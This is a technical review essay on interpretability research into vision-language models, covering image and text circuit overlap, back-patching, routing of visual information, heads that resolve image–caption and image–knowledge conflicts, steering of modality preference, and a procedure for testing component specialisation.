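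They divide each circuit by position into three sub-circuits. The data sub-circuit covers the positions of the image or its text equivalent, the query sub-circuit covers the positions of the question, and the generation sub-circuit covers the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

### How far the circuits overlap

The researchers measure the overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. If two circuits have ten components each and share four, they contain 16 different components in total, so the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. Random circuits of the same sizes would also share a few components, so the researchers rescale the result to make the random overlap 0% and the overlap of identical circuits 100%. If random circuits overlapped by 5%, the 25% would become (25 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 21%.

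At the data positions, they could not match single words to single image patches, so they compared only which heads and neurons were involved. Even then, the overlap there was close to zero, while it averaged 12% at the query positions and 38% at the last position. The 12% is the most surprising result because the question is worded almost identically in both versions.

High overlaps are hard to reach on this scale, however, when the circuits differ in size. For colour ordering, Qwen2-VL's text circuit contains 2% of components and its image circuit contains 8%. Even if the whole text circuit lay inside the image circuit, the overlap would be only 2/8, or 25%. Much of the difference in size probably comes from the image positions, so the limit at the query positions may be higher. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one would avoid the problem.

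It would also help to know how much two circuits for the same version of a task overlap. If circuits found with two different sets of text prompts overlapped by only 40%, a 38% overlap between the text and image circuits would be almost as high as one could expect. Nikankin and colleagues report no such comparison.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence from a much smaller model in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained the model from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards and characters in strings of text. Its image encoder and language model have two layers each. For each of 6,400 examples, they switched off attention heads one after another to find the smallest set that preserved the prediction. In 73.58% of cases, the sets for images and text had no head in common.

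For comparison with that percentage, two sets of two heads, each chosen at random from 24, would be disjoint 84% of the time. Another result from the same model gives some reason to doubt that it processes quantity in images and text completely separately. It was trained on pictures of at most 49 stones and could not name any larger number of stones. But it could still judge whether a picture and a string contained the same number, with more than 70% accuracy over much of the range from 50 to 99. The model evidently combined information about quantity from the two modalities somewhere. Pang and colleagues also found a similar gap between counting in text and in images in Qwen3-VL-32B, but they did not trace its heads.

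### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Two circuits can use different components to perform the same function. To test whether the image and text circuits do this, Nikankin and colleagues swap one sub-circuit at a time between them, exchanging the lists of components rather than the activations. For example, in a text prompt they leave intact the query components selected for the image version and overwrite those that appear only in the text version's list. They then measure the hybrid circuit's faithfulness on the text task, do the reverse for the image task, and average the two scores.

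The scale runs from 0% for a hybrid with a random sub-circuit of the same size to 100% for the original circuit. If the original scores 82%, the random hybrid 30% and the real hybrid 75%, the result is (75 − 30) / (82 − 30), or 87%.

Exchanging the query or generation sub-circuits had little effect in any of the tasks. Exchanging the data sub-circuits lowered faithfulness to the level of random components, even though the researchers let the exchanged components act at every data position. They conclude that the model processes the question and produces the answer in equivalent ways for both versions of a task, but processes the data differently.

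The result for the data positions is clearer, since the components chosen for one modality were no better than random ones for the other. The result for the query positions is harder to interpret because the two lists share 12% of their components. That figure counts all components equally, but a few may account for most of the effect. If both lists contain those few, the hybrid works because it still has them, and its success is not evidence that the other components are equivalent. Exchanging only the components that the lists do not share would settle whether they are.

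### Feeding later image representations back

The researchers then asked whether the difference at the data positions explains the lower accuracy on images. For each image position, they took the highest cosine similarity between its vector and the vectors of the matching text prompt in the same layer. On average, this similarity rose through the layers but became high only late in the model, after information had moved from the image to the later positions. Image representations may therefore become most like text too late for the model to use them in answering the question.

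The team used back-patching to make image vectors from later layers available sooner. They ran the model once on an image prompt and recorded the vectors at all the image positions in a later layer or a few neighbouring layers. They then ran the same prompt again and put those vectors into earlier layers. This doesn't change the model's weights or give it new information, but the image in effect passes through some layers twice.

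Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on sentiment made up about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task, while Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 points on factual recall. On 3,000 questions from the general benchmark VQAv2, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma. Repeating the procedure usually made the results worse.

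These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the team tried many combinations of layers and reported the best for each model and task. They don't report using separate sets of prompts to choose the layers and measure the gain. To control for the extra computation, they also back-patched the text prompts, which gained less than the image prompts in about 79% of cases. But text had less room to improve. Qwen2-VL already answered 99.2% of the typed calculations correctly, so it could gain at most 0.8 points on them, compared with 32.4 on the pictures.

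The experiment helps explain why Qwen2-VL counts less accurately from images (70.9%) than from text (79.3%). The accuracy figures alone are equally compatible with a failure to see the objects, understand the question or produce the number. Exchanging sub-circuits locates the difference at the image positions. Changing the vectors at those positions then raised accuracy by about 4 points, roughly half of the gap. The improvement came from information the model had already extracted, so the image encoder can't be the sole cause of the gap.

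### Do image tokens need less processing?

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) explains differently why models use images less well than text. It proposes that image tokens already carry much of their meaning when they reach the language model, because the image encoder has processed them, whereas a word's vector starts with little more than the word's spelling and common associations. The early layers would then mainly process the text, and the model would use the image only near the final layers.

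In their main experiment, they moved representations in the opposite direction from back-patching, taking vectors from layers 2–4 and putting them into the last three layers, at either the image positions or the text positions. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the change, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

| Model | Early vectors at image positions | Early vectors at text positions |
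|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

Shanbhag and colleagues take this as evidence that image representations hardly change inside the language model, but the two interventions are not comparable. The model produces its answer from the last text position, so restoring that position to its layer 4 state erases the answer. The image positions can affect the answer only if a later position still attends to them. An effect close to zero could therefore mean either that the early vectors work as well as the late ones or that later positions have stopped attending to the image by then. Inserting late vectors from a different photograph would distinguish these explanations, since the answer would change only if later positions were still attending to the image.

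Another result conflicts with their claim that text needs the full depth of the network. In PaliGemma2-10B, putting text vectors from layers 2–6 into the last layers lowered the logit of the correct answer by 16.70, but using vectors from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. By about halfway through the 42 layers, the text positions therefore seem to contain most of the information needed for the answer.

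The team also switched off the heads in PaliGemma-3B that attend most to the image. A judging model rated 83% of captions as accurate before the change, 81% without five heads, 78% without ten and 66% without twenty. Accuracy on questions started at 68% and was 72%, 72% and 68% after the same removals, so only captioning got worse. Without a control that removes other heads, the captioning result doesn't show that these heads matter more for captioning than others do.

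In a third experiment, replacing eight image tokens with their nearest text tokens increased the attention to those positions. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that the extra attention must be due to modality because the replacement preserves meaning. But the nearest text token may be quite far from the image token it replaces, and they didn't test whether the model still understood the image. They also didn't compare accuracy on matching image and text tasks. Their theory about the order of processing is compatible with an accuracy gap between the two kinds of task, but these experiments don't show that the order causes one.

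### Two routes from the image to the answer

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) report in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that whether the model still reads the image positions in its late layers depends on the task. They distinguish a direct pathway, in which the last position reads the image tokens itself, from a text-mediated one, in which the question's positions collect the information first. They asked their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to name an object, say where one object is relative to another, or say where an object is in the picture. They used both drawings of coloured shapes and photographs.

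Each experiment pairs two images that have the same question but different answers. For questions about left and right, a photograph is paired with its mirror image. The researchers run the model on the first image but replace the vectors at the question's positions, in every layer, with those from the run on the second image. The image positions then hold evidence for the first image's answer, and the question's positions hold evidence for the second's. If the model gives the second image's answer, it was getting the information from the question's positions.

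They also blocked attention along each route. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points accuracy changed when the question could not attend to the image and when the last position could not.

| Task | Images | Answers that followed the question's positions | Image to question blocked | Image to last position blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
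| Object recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Spatial relations | Shapes | 98.0% | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 91.4% | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Location | Shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location | Photographs | 89.9% | −18.3 | +3.6 |

In normal use, the model uses the direct route for object recognition and the text-mediated route for spatial relations. For questions about location, it uses the direct route with simple shapes and the text-mediated route with photographs, perhaps because in a photograph it first has to find the object among others. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route, but rephrasing the question did not change the route for any task.

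Patching single layers shows when the information moves. Replacing the vectors at the image positions stops affecting the answer after the intermediate layers for spatial relations, but still affects it late in the model for recognition. The near-zero effects in *Process then Retrieve* could therefore have either explanation, depending on which route the model used.

The first result was that recognition takes the direct route, but the last column of the table shows that blocking that route does no harm. To explain this, Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and supplied the question's positions with vectors from a run on the real image. The model named the shapes correctly in every case and the photographed objects in 81.9%. So the question's positions contain enough information to identify the object, which the model normally doesn't use but can use when the direct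 route is blocked.

Blocking attention can therefore show what a model can do without a connection, but not whether it normally uses that connection. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* acknowledges the same limit in its own experiments.

The result also depends on the scoring method. In the noise experiment on shape location, accuracy was 100%, but the probability of the right answer recovered only 8% of its normal value. The correct direction ranked first among the permitted answers, but in 399 of 400 cases the model's most probable word was "center", which was not a permitted answer.

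The patching results were similar in Qwen3-VL versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters and in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this pattern less well. Salazar and colleagues report that its patching results for recognition match those of the other models, which would mean it uses the direct route. But when they blocked the question from attending to the image, its accuracy on shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, even though the last position could still attend to the image. Either the direct route alone isn't enough in this model, or blocking this attention damaged the processing of the question itself.

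### Replacing noise with a second image

The switch between routes is a particular problem for circuit searches that use noise as the corrupted input. In object recognition, patching with a noisy image would have identified the text positions as the source of the answer, even though the paired images showed that the model was not using them. Noise also removes far more than the answer (the cat's colour). It erases the cat, the sink and every sign that the input is a photograph, so a component may appear important because the model needs it to process any picture.

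Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues had already proposed paired images as a general solution in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025). Their method, NOTICE, corrupts an image by swapping it for one that differs in one respect, such as replacing a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. Each question offers two options, such as whether a person is happy or angry. To corrupt the text, they replace both options with wrong ones from another question. They used three datasets: one on subjects, verbs and objects, one on states of things, such as "modern" buildings, and one on facial expressions.

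The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, a model in which the text positions read the image through separate cross-attention layers. Patching the feed-forward parts of BLIP had large effects in the middle layers with paired images, but only in the last layer with noise. Paired images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion gave nearly the same pattern as real ones.

Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer paired images partly because earlier work found that the middle layers of language models are important. This is weak support, because a method should not count as better just for giving the expected result. The agreement with generated images shows that the result does not depend on one set of photographs, but both methods change the image's content in the same way. The stronger argument for paired images is that a photograph of a goat, unlike noise, is an ordinary input for the model.

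### Heads that matter for both kinds of input

They next looked for attention heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in every dataset, which they call universal heads. Some qualified only when the image was corrupted, some only when the text was, and others in both cases.

| Model | Image only | Both | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 | 7 | 2 |
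| BLIP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The paper's table repeats one of LLaVA's shared heads, and gives another a different number from the main text. Seven is the count without the repetition.)

To find out what the universal heads do, the researchers looked at where they attend. BLIP's shared head links a word to the parts of the image that show it, such as an emotion to the area around the mouth. The image-only head mostly attends away from the object, and the text-only head spreads attention away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive most of it. All seven of LLaVA's shared heads also spread attention away from such patches. These heads may therefore perform a general function rather than represent a concept shared by images and text.

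The shared heads are compatible with the largely separate circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found, though the two results seem to conflict. In LLaVA, NOTICE patches the heads at the marker that opens the model's turn, immediately before the answer. Seven of the 21 universal heads there (33%) are shared. That is close to the 38% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues report for the last position, although they studied other models and included neurons.

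The text tasks in the two studies also differ. In NOTICE, the photograph is present in every run, and corrupting the text only changes the options in the question. A head that helps match the photograph to an option will therefore matter whether the experimenter corrupts the photograph or the options. Nikankin and colleagues replace the picture with a written description of its contents. Patching LLaVA's seven shared heads in text-only prompts like these would show whether the heads also matter when there is no image.

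## When image and text disagree, which components decide?

Nikankin and colleagues gave a model the same problem separately as a picture and as text. Other researchers give a model an image together with text that contradicts it. For example, a photograph of a dog might have the caption "a photo of a cat", so that the model's answer shows which source it followed. If the caption were "a photo of a dog", the answer "dog" could come from either source.

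The conflict also makes a component's effect easier to interpret. When the image and caption agree, a head that strengthens "dog" may be drawing on either one, but when they conflict, it favours one source's answer over the other's. Hiding the image or the caption also separates the two, but it can't show which source the model would follow when it has both.

### A dog with a cat's caption

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, made conflicting image-caption pairs from five image datasets by giving each picture a caption with a randomly chosen wrong label. Four of the datasets show animals, vehicles and other objects. The fifth, CUB-Color, shows birds, and its captions give the wrong colour. The model has to say either what is in the image or what the caption says, choosing from five options that include both answers.

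Hua and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on images paired with conflicting captions, asking about one or the other. Almost all the models did worse than when they had only the source they were asked about, and most of their wrong answers matched the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image, so they favoured the image.

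Qwen2.5-VL's results depended on the dataset. On Pascal VOC it was right about the image in 91.7% of cases and about the caption in 86.0%, but on CIFAR-10 the figures were 34.5% and 98.3%. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the model may have been less certain of what they showed. That would fit *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), which links a model's preference to its uncertainty about each source on its own.

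### How far the representations follow each source

When the model answered wrongly, it may still have encoded the right answer. After the early layers, probes recovered both the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy, whichever the question was about. Another probe detected whether the image and caption agreed, and its accuracy peaked in later layers than the label probes' did. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that LLaVA-OneVision detects and resolves conflicts at different stages of the network.

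Hua and colleagues then asked which label shaped the representations more. They sorted the vectors for conflicting pairs into as many clusters as there were classes, without using the labels. They compared the clusters with the image labels and with the caption labels using the V-Measure, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The result is a gap:

V-Measure gap = (match with the labels of the source in question) − (match with the labels of the other source)

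For example, the classes dog, cat and horse give six conflicting pairs. If the clusters match the image labels exactly, the V-Measure is 1 for the image labels and 0.37 for the caption labels. The second figure is above zero because dog pictures never have the caption "dog". The gap is 0.63 for a question about the image and −0.63 for a question about the caption.

On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's clusters changed with the question, and the gap was 0.567 for image questions and 0.502 for caption questions. On CIFAR-100, the clusters followed the caption whatever the question, and the gap for image questions was −0.277. Across all combinations of model, dataset and question type, the gap correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

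That correlation comes from the last layer, where the vectors are one step from the output. Vectors that lead to the same answer tend to be similar there, so a strong correlation is almost unavoidable. The correlation shows where the preference becomes visible but doesn't explain how it arises.

### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues looked for a cause by multiplying the output of one attention head at a time by a number α, at the last position of the prompt. They tried 21 values of α from −10 to 10. A value of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes it, and 10 multiplies its output by ten. They used 100 conflicting image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC and asked Qwen2.5-VL about both the image and the caption in each pair.

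The definitions depend on what happens as α rises:

- A router head makes the right answer more frequent for both kinds of question.
- An image promotion head makes the image's answer more frequent for both, so accuracy rises on image questions and falls on caption questions.
- A caption promotion head does the reverse.

Testing with only one kind of question could not distinguish these heads, because a router head and an image promotion head both raise accuracy on image questions.

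The researchers then multiplied one head of each type by 10 and tested it on all five datasets. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in per cent, first on image questions and then on caption questions.

| Head multiplied by 10 | Pascal VOC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | CUB-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7, 86.0 | 34.5, 98.3 | 31.4, 98.4 | 88.3, 86.6 | 59.4, 78.1 |
| Router (layer 11, head 14) | 95.2, 92.3 | 44.5, 98.1 | 40.6, 97.5 | 91.3, 88.3 | 60.8, 73.2 |
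| Image promotion (layer 19, head 26) | 96.3, 55.0 | 47.5, 90.5 | 41.5, 89.0 | 92.7, 68.0 | 63.1, 43.5 |
| Caption promotion (layer 13, head 26) | 73.5, 96.3 | 24.8, 99.3 | 24.5, 98.8 | 70.2, 95.2 | 40.3, 95.6 |

The two promotion heads behave as defined on all five datasets, including four that were not used to select them. General damage to the model would not so consistently raise accuracy on one kind of question and lower it on the other. The router head is less reliable, because it lowers accuracy on CUB-Color captions by 4.9 points. It also improves accuracy on image questions less than the image promotion head does on every dataset, but it harms accuracy on caption questions much less.

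These heads explain only part of the model's behaviour. On CIFAR-10, amplifying the image promotion head raises accuracy on image questions by 13 points, which corrects about a fifth of the errors. The effect of amplifying a head to ten times its normal strength may also differ from what the head normally contributes.

### Fitting the definition and improving accuracy

Hua and colleagues rank heads in two ways. The first ranking uses the total change in accuracy across all values of α, which shows how clearly a head fits its definition. The second uses the largest improvement over the unmodified model, which they call intervenability. Among image promotion heads, head 7 in layer 12 ranks highest in the first ranking, and head 26 in layer 19 ranks highest in the second.

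The following invented figures for image questions show how the rankings can differ.

| Head | Accuracy at α = −10 | At α = 1 | At α = 10 | Total change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 92% | 93% | 73 points | 1 point |
| Q | 75% | 92% | 97% | 22 points | 5 points |

Head P influences the answer far more than head Q, but P already has nearly its full effect at normal strength, while Q would contribute more if strengthened. A head that raises accuracy up to α = 4 and lowers it beyond that could also be useful, but it would not fit a definition that requires accuracy to rise steadily with α.

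The two sets overlap only partly because one measures how much control a head has and the other how much room it leaves for improvement. Neither directly measures how much the model normally relies on a head. The results at α = 0 would come closer, since they amount to an ordinary ablation.

### Where the model commits to an answer

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (ICML 2026) introduced CLEVR-CONFLICT, a set of images paired with text that contradicts them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of these cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%.

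The researchers tracked how each model's answer developed using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers. LLaVA's answer became fixed around the middle of the network, while Qwen's flipped sharply in the late layers. The researchers also identified the module that connects the image encoder to the language model as the point where visual information enters, which was expected because the language model has no other access to the picture.

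Replacing the feed-forward outputs in the layers where the answer forms flipped 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers but 23.4% of LLaVA's. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture, saying that the decision is concentrated in Qwen and distributed in LLaVA.

However, the two percentages refer to very different groups of cases. Qwen followed the text in at most 19.3% of conflicts, so the intervention changed at most 14% of all its answers. LLaVA followed the text in up to 90.8% of conflicts, so the intervention changed up to 21% of all its answers. Because Qwen usually follows the image, its text-following answers may be close decisions that almost any disturbance would reverse. Comparing only cases in which both models were equally confident of the text's answer would help separate this explanation from the architectural one.

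The feed-forward parts favoured the text's answer only when conflicting text was present. The researchers therefore describe them as an amplifier rather than a switch. They also found a fixed vector that pushes answers towards the image or the text when added to the model's activations. According to the paper, the findings extend to natural photographs from COCO.

Attention heads also contribute to following the text. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) examined five models that accepted a false statement about an image, using path patching, a form of activation patching that traces a component's effect along chosen connections. Some heads drove the error and others counteracted it, and the driving effects were spread more widely.

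### The image against stored knowledge

A picture of a blue strawberry creates another kind of conflict, because the model has learned in training that strawberries are red. With the dog and the caption, both answers are in the input, and heads can attend to either. The strawberry's usual colour is stored in the model's weights, so no input token contains it. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) found that linear classifiers can distinguish types of conflict from a model's internal representations, which is another reason to treat them separately.

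Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models 467 pictures of recoloured objects and asked what colour each object was "here" or "usually". When asked for the usual colour, the models gave it in only 17.7–55.7% of cases, compared with at least 91% when the picture showed the normal colour. The rest of the study covers only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model.

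The researchers kept the picture fixed and patched activations between the two questions, one head at a time, at the last position. They measured how far this moved the answer in each direction and combined the two measurements into one score. They selected heads whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average. Patching a "promoting" head moved the answer towards that of the run the activation came from, and patching a "suppressing" head moved it away.

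The paper describes the 2.5–4.8% of heads selected in this way as causally necessary for answering from knowledge. That range includes the suppressing heads, whose removal has much weaker effects; the promoting heads alone make up 1.6–3.8%. Even this smaller range partly results from the selection rule, because about 4.6% of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than two standard deviations from the average. The removal experiments are better evidence that few heads matter.

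The next table shows the percentage of answers that flipped to the competing colour. The last two columns come from a second search, in which the researchers kept the question fixed and varied the picture.

| Model | Heads found by varying the question: knowledge answers | Image answers | Heads found by varying the picture: knowledge answers | Image answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
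| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override the image with knowledge. The first search supports this in all five models. In the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, however, the second search found heads that matter more for image answers than for knowledge answers. This completes a double dissociation in these three models, so their image answers also depend on particular heads. Image answers are still harder to disrupt in all five models, since no removal flipped more than 40.6% of them.

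Lietzow and colleagues also acknowledge that the first search may partly find heads that distinguish "here" from "usually". They suggest varying the question and the picture together to see whether the heads have an extra effect when the two sources conflict.

Some of the selected heads in late layers write the answer directly, with outputs that point towards the word for the colour. Most of the others seem to redirect information. In Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads attend more to the image when the question is about the picture, but in PaliGemma their attention hardly changes.

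The heads are not specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search on strange scenes from the WHOOPS! dataset, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again across the five models. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes. Removing the heads found in this search flipped 38.1–59.3% of knowledge answers and 3.7–14.3% of image answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues also used WHOOPS! scenes in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* and found a small set of heads that mediate between image and knowledge.

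Hua et al. and Lietzow et al. both studied the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Lietzow's first search selected 29 heads, the earliest in layer 17, and none of them is among the three in Hua's intervention table. This is only weak evidence that different heads handle the two conflicts, because the studies also used different methods. Scaling Hua's three heads while asking the model about blue strawberries would test this directly.

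### Measuring and steering a preference

In the experiments with dogs and strawberries, the question specifies whether to use the image or the text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, used questions that don't specify a source. Their benchmark, MC², has 2,000 photographs, each paired with a question and a passage that supports a different answer from the photograph. Every model tested was over 95% accurate when given only the image or only the passage, so a model's choice between them should rarely result from failing to understand one.

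The model chooses between two answers, and then again with the options in reverse order. If its choice changes, the answer doesn't count. The vision ratio is

vision ratio = (answers that follow the image) / (answers that follow the image + answers that follow the text)

Most of the 20 open models followed the text more often than the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a vision ratio of 13.4%, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 tended to follow the image. Within each family, larger models followed the image more often than smaller ones.

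To change the preference, Zhang and colleagues gave the model each question twice, once with an instruction to answer from the text and once with an instruction to answer from the image. They subtracted the two vectors at the last input token in a chosen layer and averaged the differences over many questions. The result is a direction u that points towards the text. Writing x for the vectors of the text runs, the steering vector is

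s = w × u, where w = (average length of x) / (length of u)

so s is as long as the average vector in that layer. Adding s at every token pushes the model towards the text, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the image. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the chosen source.

| Model | Steered towards | Unmodified | Instruction only | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
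| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9% | 31.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3% | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5% | 52.8% | 57.1% |

All four changes go against the model's original preference. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* found this much harder than reinforcing the preference. However, steering does not always outperform simpler methods by much. Giving Qwen2.5-VL four worked examples in the prompt raised its figure to 61.1%.

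The experiment shows that a direction in the model's activations can control its preference between image and text. It doesn't show which heads or neurons normally produce that direction. The direction also comes from explicit instructions, so it may represent an instruction to use one source rather than the model's own preference without one.

### Does the preference hold for ordinary inputs?

A model's preference for image or text can change from one test to another, even when the two conflict. Qwen2.5-VL followed the image in 80.7% of cases on CLEVR-CONFLICT but in only 34.5% on CIFAR-10, where the question asked for the image's answer. LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image in Hua and colleagues' tests and the text in Zhang and colleagues'. *Mixed Signals* found that models favoured text on simple questions and shifted towards images as questions became more complex. *Vision-Language Models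 Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) compares models to observers that weigh uncertain evidence but lean towards one side, which would allow the same model to follow different sources in different tests.

When the image and text agree, it is harder to tell which one the model used. Hua and colleagues found that a matching caption usually improved accuracy on questions about images compared with the image alone, but the model may have either combined the two or read the answer from the caption.

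Zhang and colleagues report stronger evidence of a link to performance in ordinary use. Across ten models, the vision ratio had a rank correlation of 0.964 with average accuracy on seven standard visual benchmarks. But the models also differ in size and training, and a better image encoder or language model could raise both numbers. Steering a single model towards the image avoids this problem. With steering, Qwen2.5-VL scored 62.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, compared with 59.0% with an instruction alone. The reported comparison omits the unmodified model, so the full effect of steering is unclear.

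*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) measured two LLaVA models on questions where the image and text didn't conflict. At the layer where the model decides, about 82% of the information that predicted the answer was unique to the language side and about 6% was unique to the visual side. This resembles LLaVA's preference for text when the two conflict, but the cause may be different, because the text positions may already hold image information by that layer.

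Results for components are even harder to carry over to ordinary questions. The feed-forward parts in the CLEVR-CONFLICT study favoured the text only when it contradicted the image, so they may not favour it otherwise. To test the image promotion head in Qwen2.5-VL, one could remove it and ask the model about photographs without captions, then about captions without photographs. If accuracy fell only on the photographs, the head would also help the model use images in ordinary questions. If accuracy changed on neither, the head would probably only help the model choose between competing answers.

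## How can a specialised component be told from an artefact of the measurement?

Even if removing the image promotion head lowered accuracy only on photographs, the head might not be specialised, because questions about photographs may be easier to disrupt. A label such as "image neuron" can also reflect the scale of the activations, the number of image tokens or a cut-off that the researchers chose after seeing the results. A fixed procedure can rule out most of these explanations.

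### A procedure

Suppose the aim is to find image neurons and text neurons in a decoder model that counts objects.

1. Write every problem twice, once as a picture and once in words, as Nikankin and colleagues did with pictures and lists of seven objects. Hold back some problems for the final test.
2. Divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation over image and text tokens together. Then average within each modality, so that 576 image tokens don't outweigh 40 words.
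3. Before removing anything, fix the cut-off, the size of each group and the values that will replace the activations.
4. Repeat the selection on other problems and on another dataset, and check that it yields largely the same neurons.
5. Remove the image group, the text group and many random groups of the same size, from the same layers and with similar average activation.
6. Score every removal on both versions of the held-back problems.

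Huang and colleagues' tests of MINER show why the method for selecting neurons should be fixed in advance. They combined ten weightings of their importance measures with four selection rules. Accuracy after removing the selected neurons ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, and 0.90 is no worse than after removing random neurons. Reporting only the lowest of the 40 results would make the neurons look far more important than they do under most combinations. The number of neurons removed also matters, since removing 1% had little effect but removing 5% nearly destroyed performance.

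The selection data mattered just as much. Removing the neurons selected from video questions greatly lowered accuracy on those questions. But when Huang and colleagues added photograph captions to the selection data, removing the neurons selected that way left accuracy at 0.52, about the same as the intact model's.

The random groups need activation similar to the specialised group's because removing strongly active neurons tends to do more damage, whatever their modality. *From Heads to Neurons* showed this for LLaVA. If the random neurons are less active, removing the specialised group could do more damage just because of that difference.

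### Working out a double dissociation

The final step produces four losses. In this invented example they are in percentage points.

| Group removed | Loss on the image version | Loss on the text version |
|---|---|---|
| Image group | 12 | 1 |
| Text group | 2 | 9 |

Each group matters more for its own modality, which is a double dissociation. Its size is the interaction:

interaction = (image loss − text loss, without the image group) + (text loss − image loss, without the text group)

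Here the interaction is (12 − 1) + (9 − 2) = 18. Suppose instead that removing the image group lowers the two scores by 12 and 11 points, and removing the text group lowers them by 10 and 12. This still has the form of a double dissociation, but the interaction is only (12 − 11) + (12 − 10) = 3. Both groups are important but hardly specialised.

Testing a single group of components would not be enough to show that it is specialised. If the image version is more fragile, removing any group might lower the score by 12 points on the image version and 4 on the text version, so every group would look like an image group. The interaction between two such groups, which adds the first group's extra loss on the image version to the second group's extra loss on the text version, is (12 − 4) + (4 − 12) = 0.

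The intact model's accuracy cancels out of the interaction, leaving four accuracies. With 1,000 questions per version and accuracies near 70%, each has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is about 2.9 points, so an interaction of 3 points could easily be chance, but one of 18 could not. Calculating the interaction for many pairs of random groups gives a more direct estimate of what chance produces. The results should also include all four losses, because an interaction of 18 could come from losses of 18 and 0 points for the image group and no loss for the text group.

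By this measure, ablating the Modality Dominance Score's groups gives an interaction of only 2.9 points. Hua and colleagues amplified the heads they found in Qwen2.5-VL instead of removing them, so the calculation for those heads uses gains in place of losses. For the image promotion head and the caption promotion head, the interaction is 64 points on Pascal VOC, the dataset used to find them, and between 27 and 75 points on the four other datasets. This is strong evidence that the two heads have opposite roles when an image and its caption conflict, but it doesn't show what the model would lose without either head.

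Accuracy can also stay the same while the kinds of mistakes change. In Shanbhag and colleagues' experiment, removing up to twenty image-attending heads did not lower question-answering accuracy. But they report that the model more often gave plausible answers that did not fit the picture, such as naming a common type of object instead of the one shown. A loss of image information should produce this kind of error, so these errors are worth counting separately.

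### Selective units that hardly matter

The procedure requires removals because selectivity alone is a poor guide to importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

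A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the others has a selectivity of 0.8. If the only classes were images and text, selectivity would be the modality score on another scale, with a modality score of 0.9 corresponding to a selectivity of 0.8.

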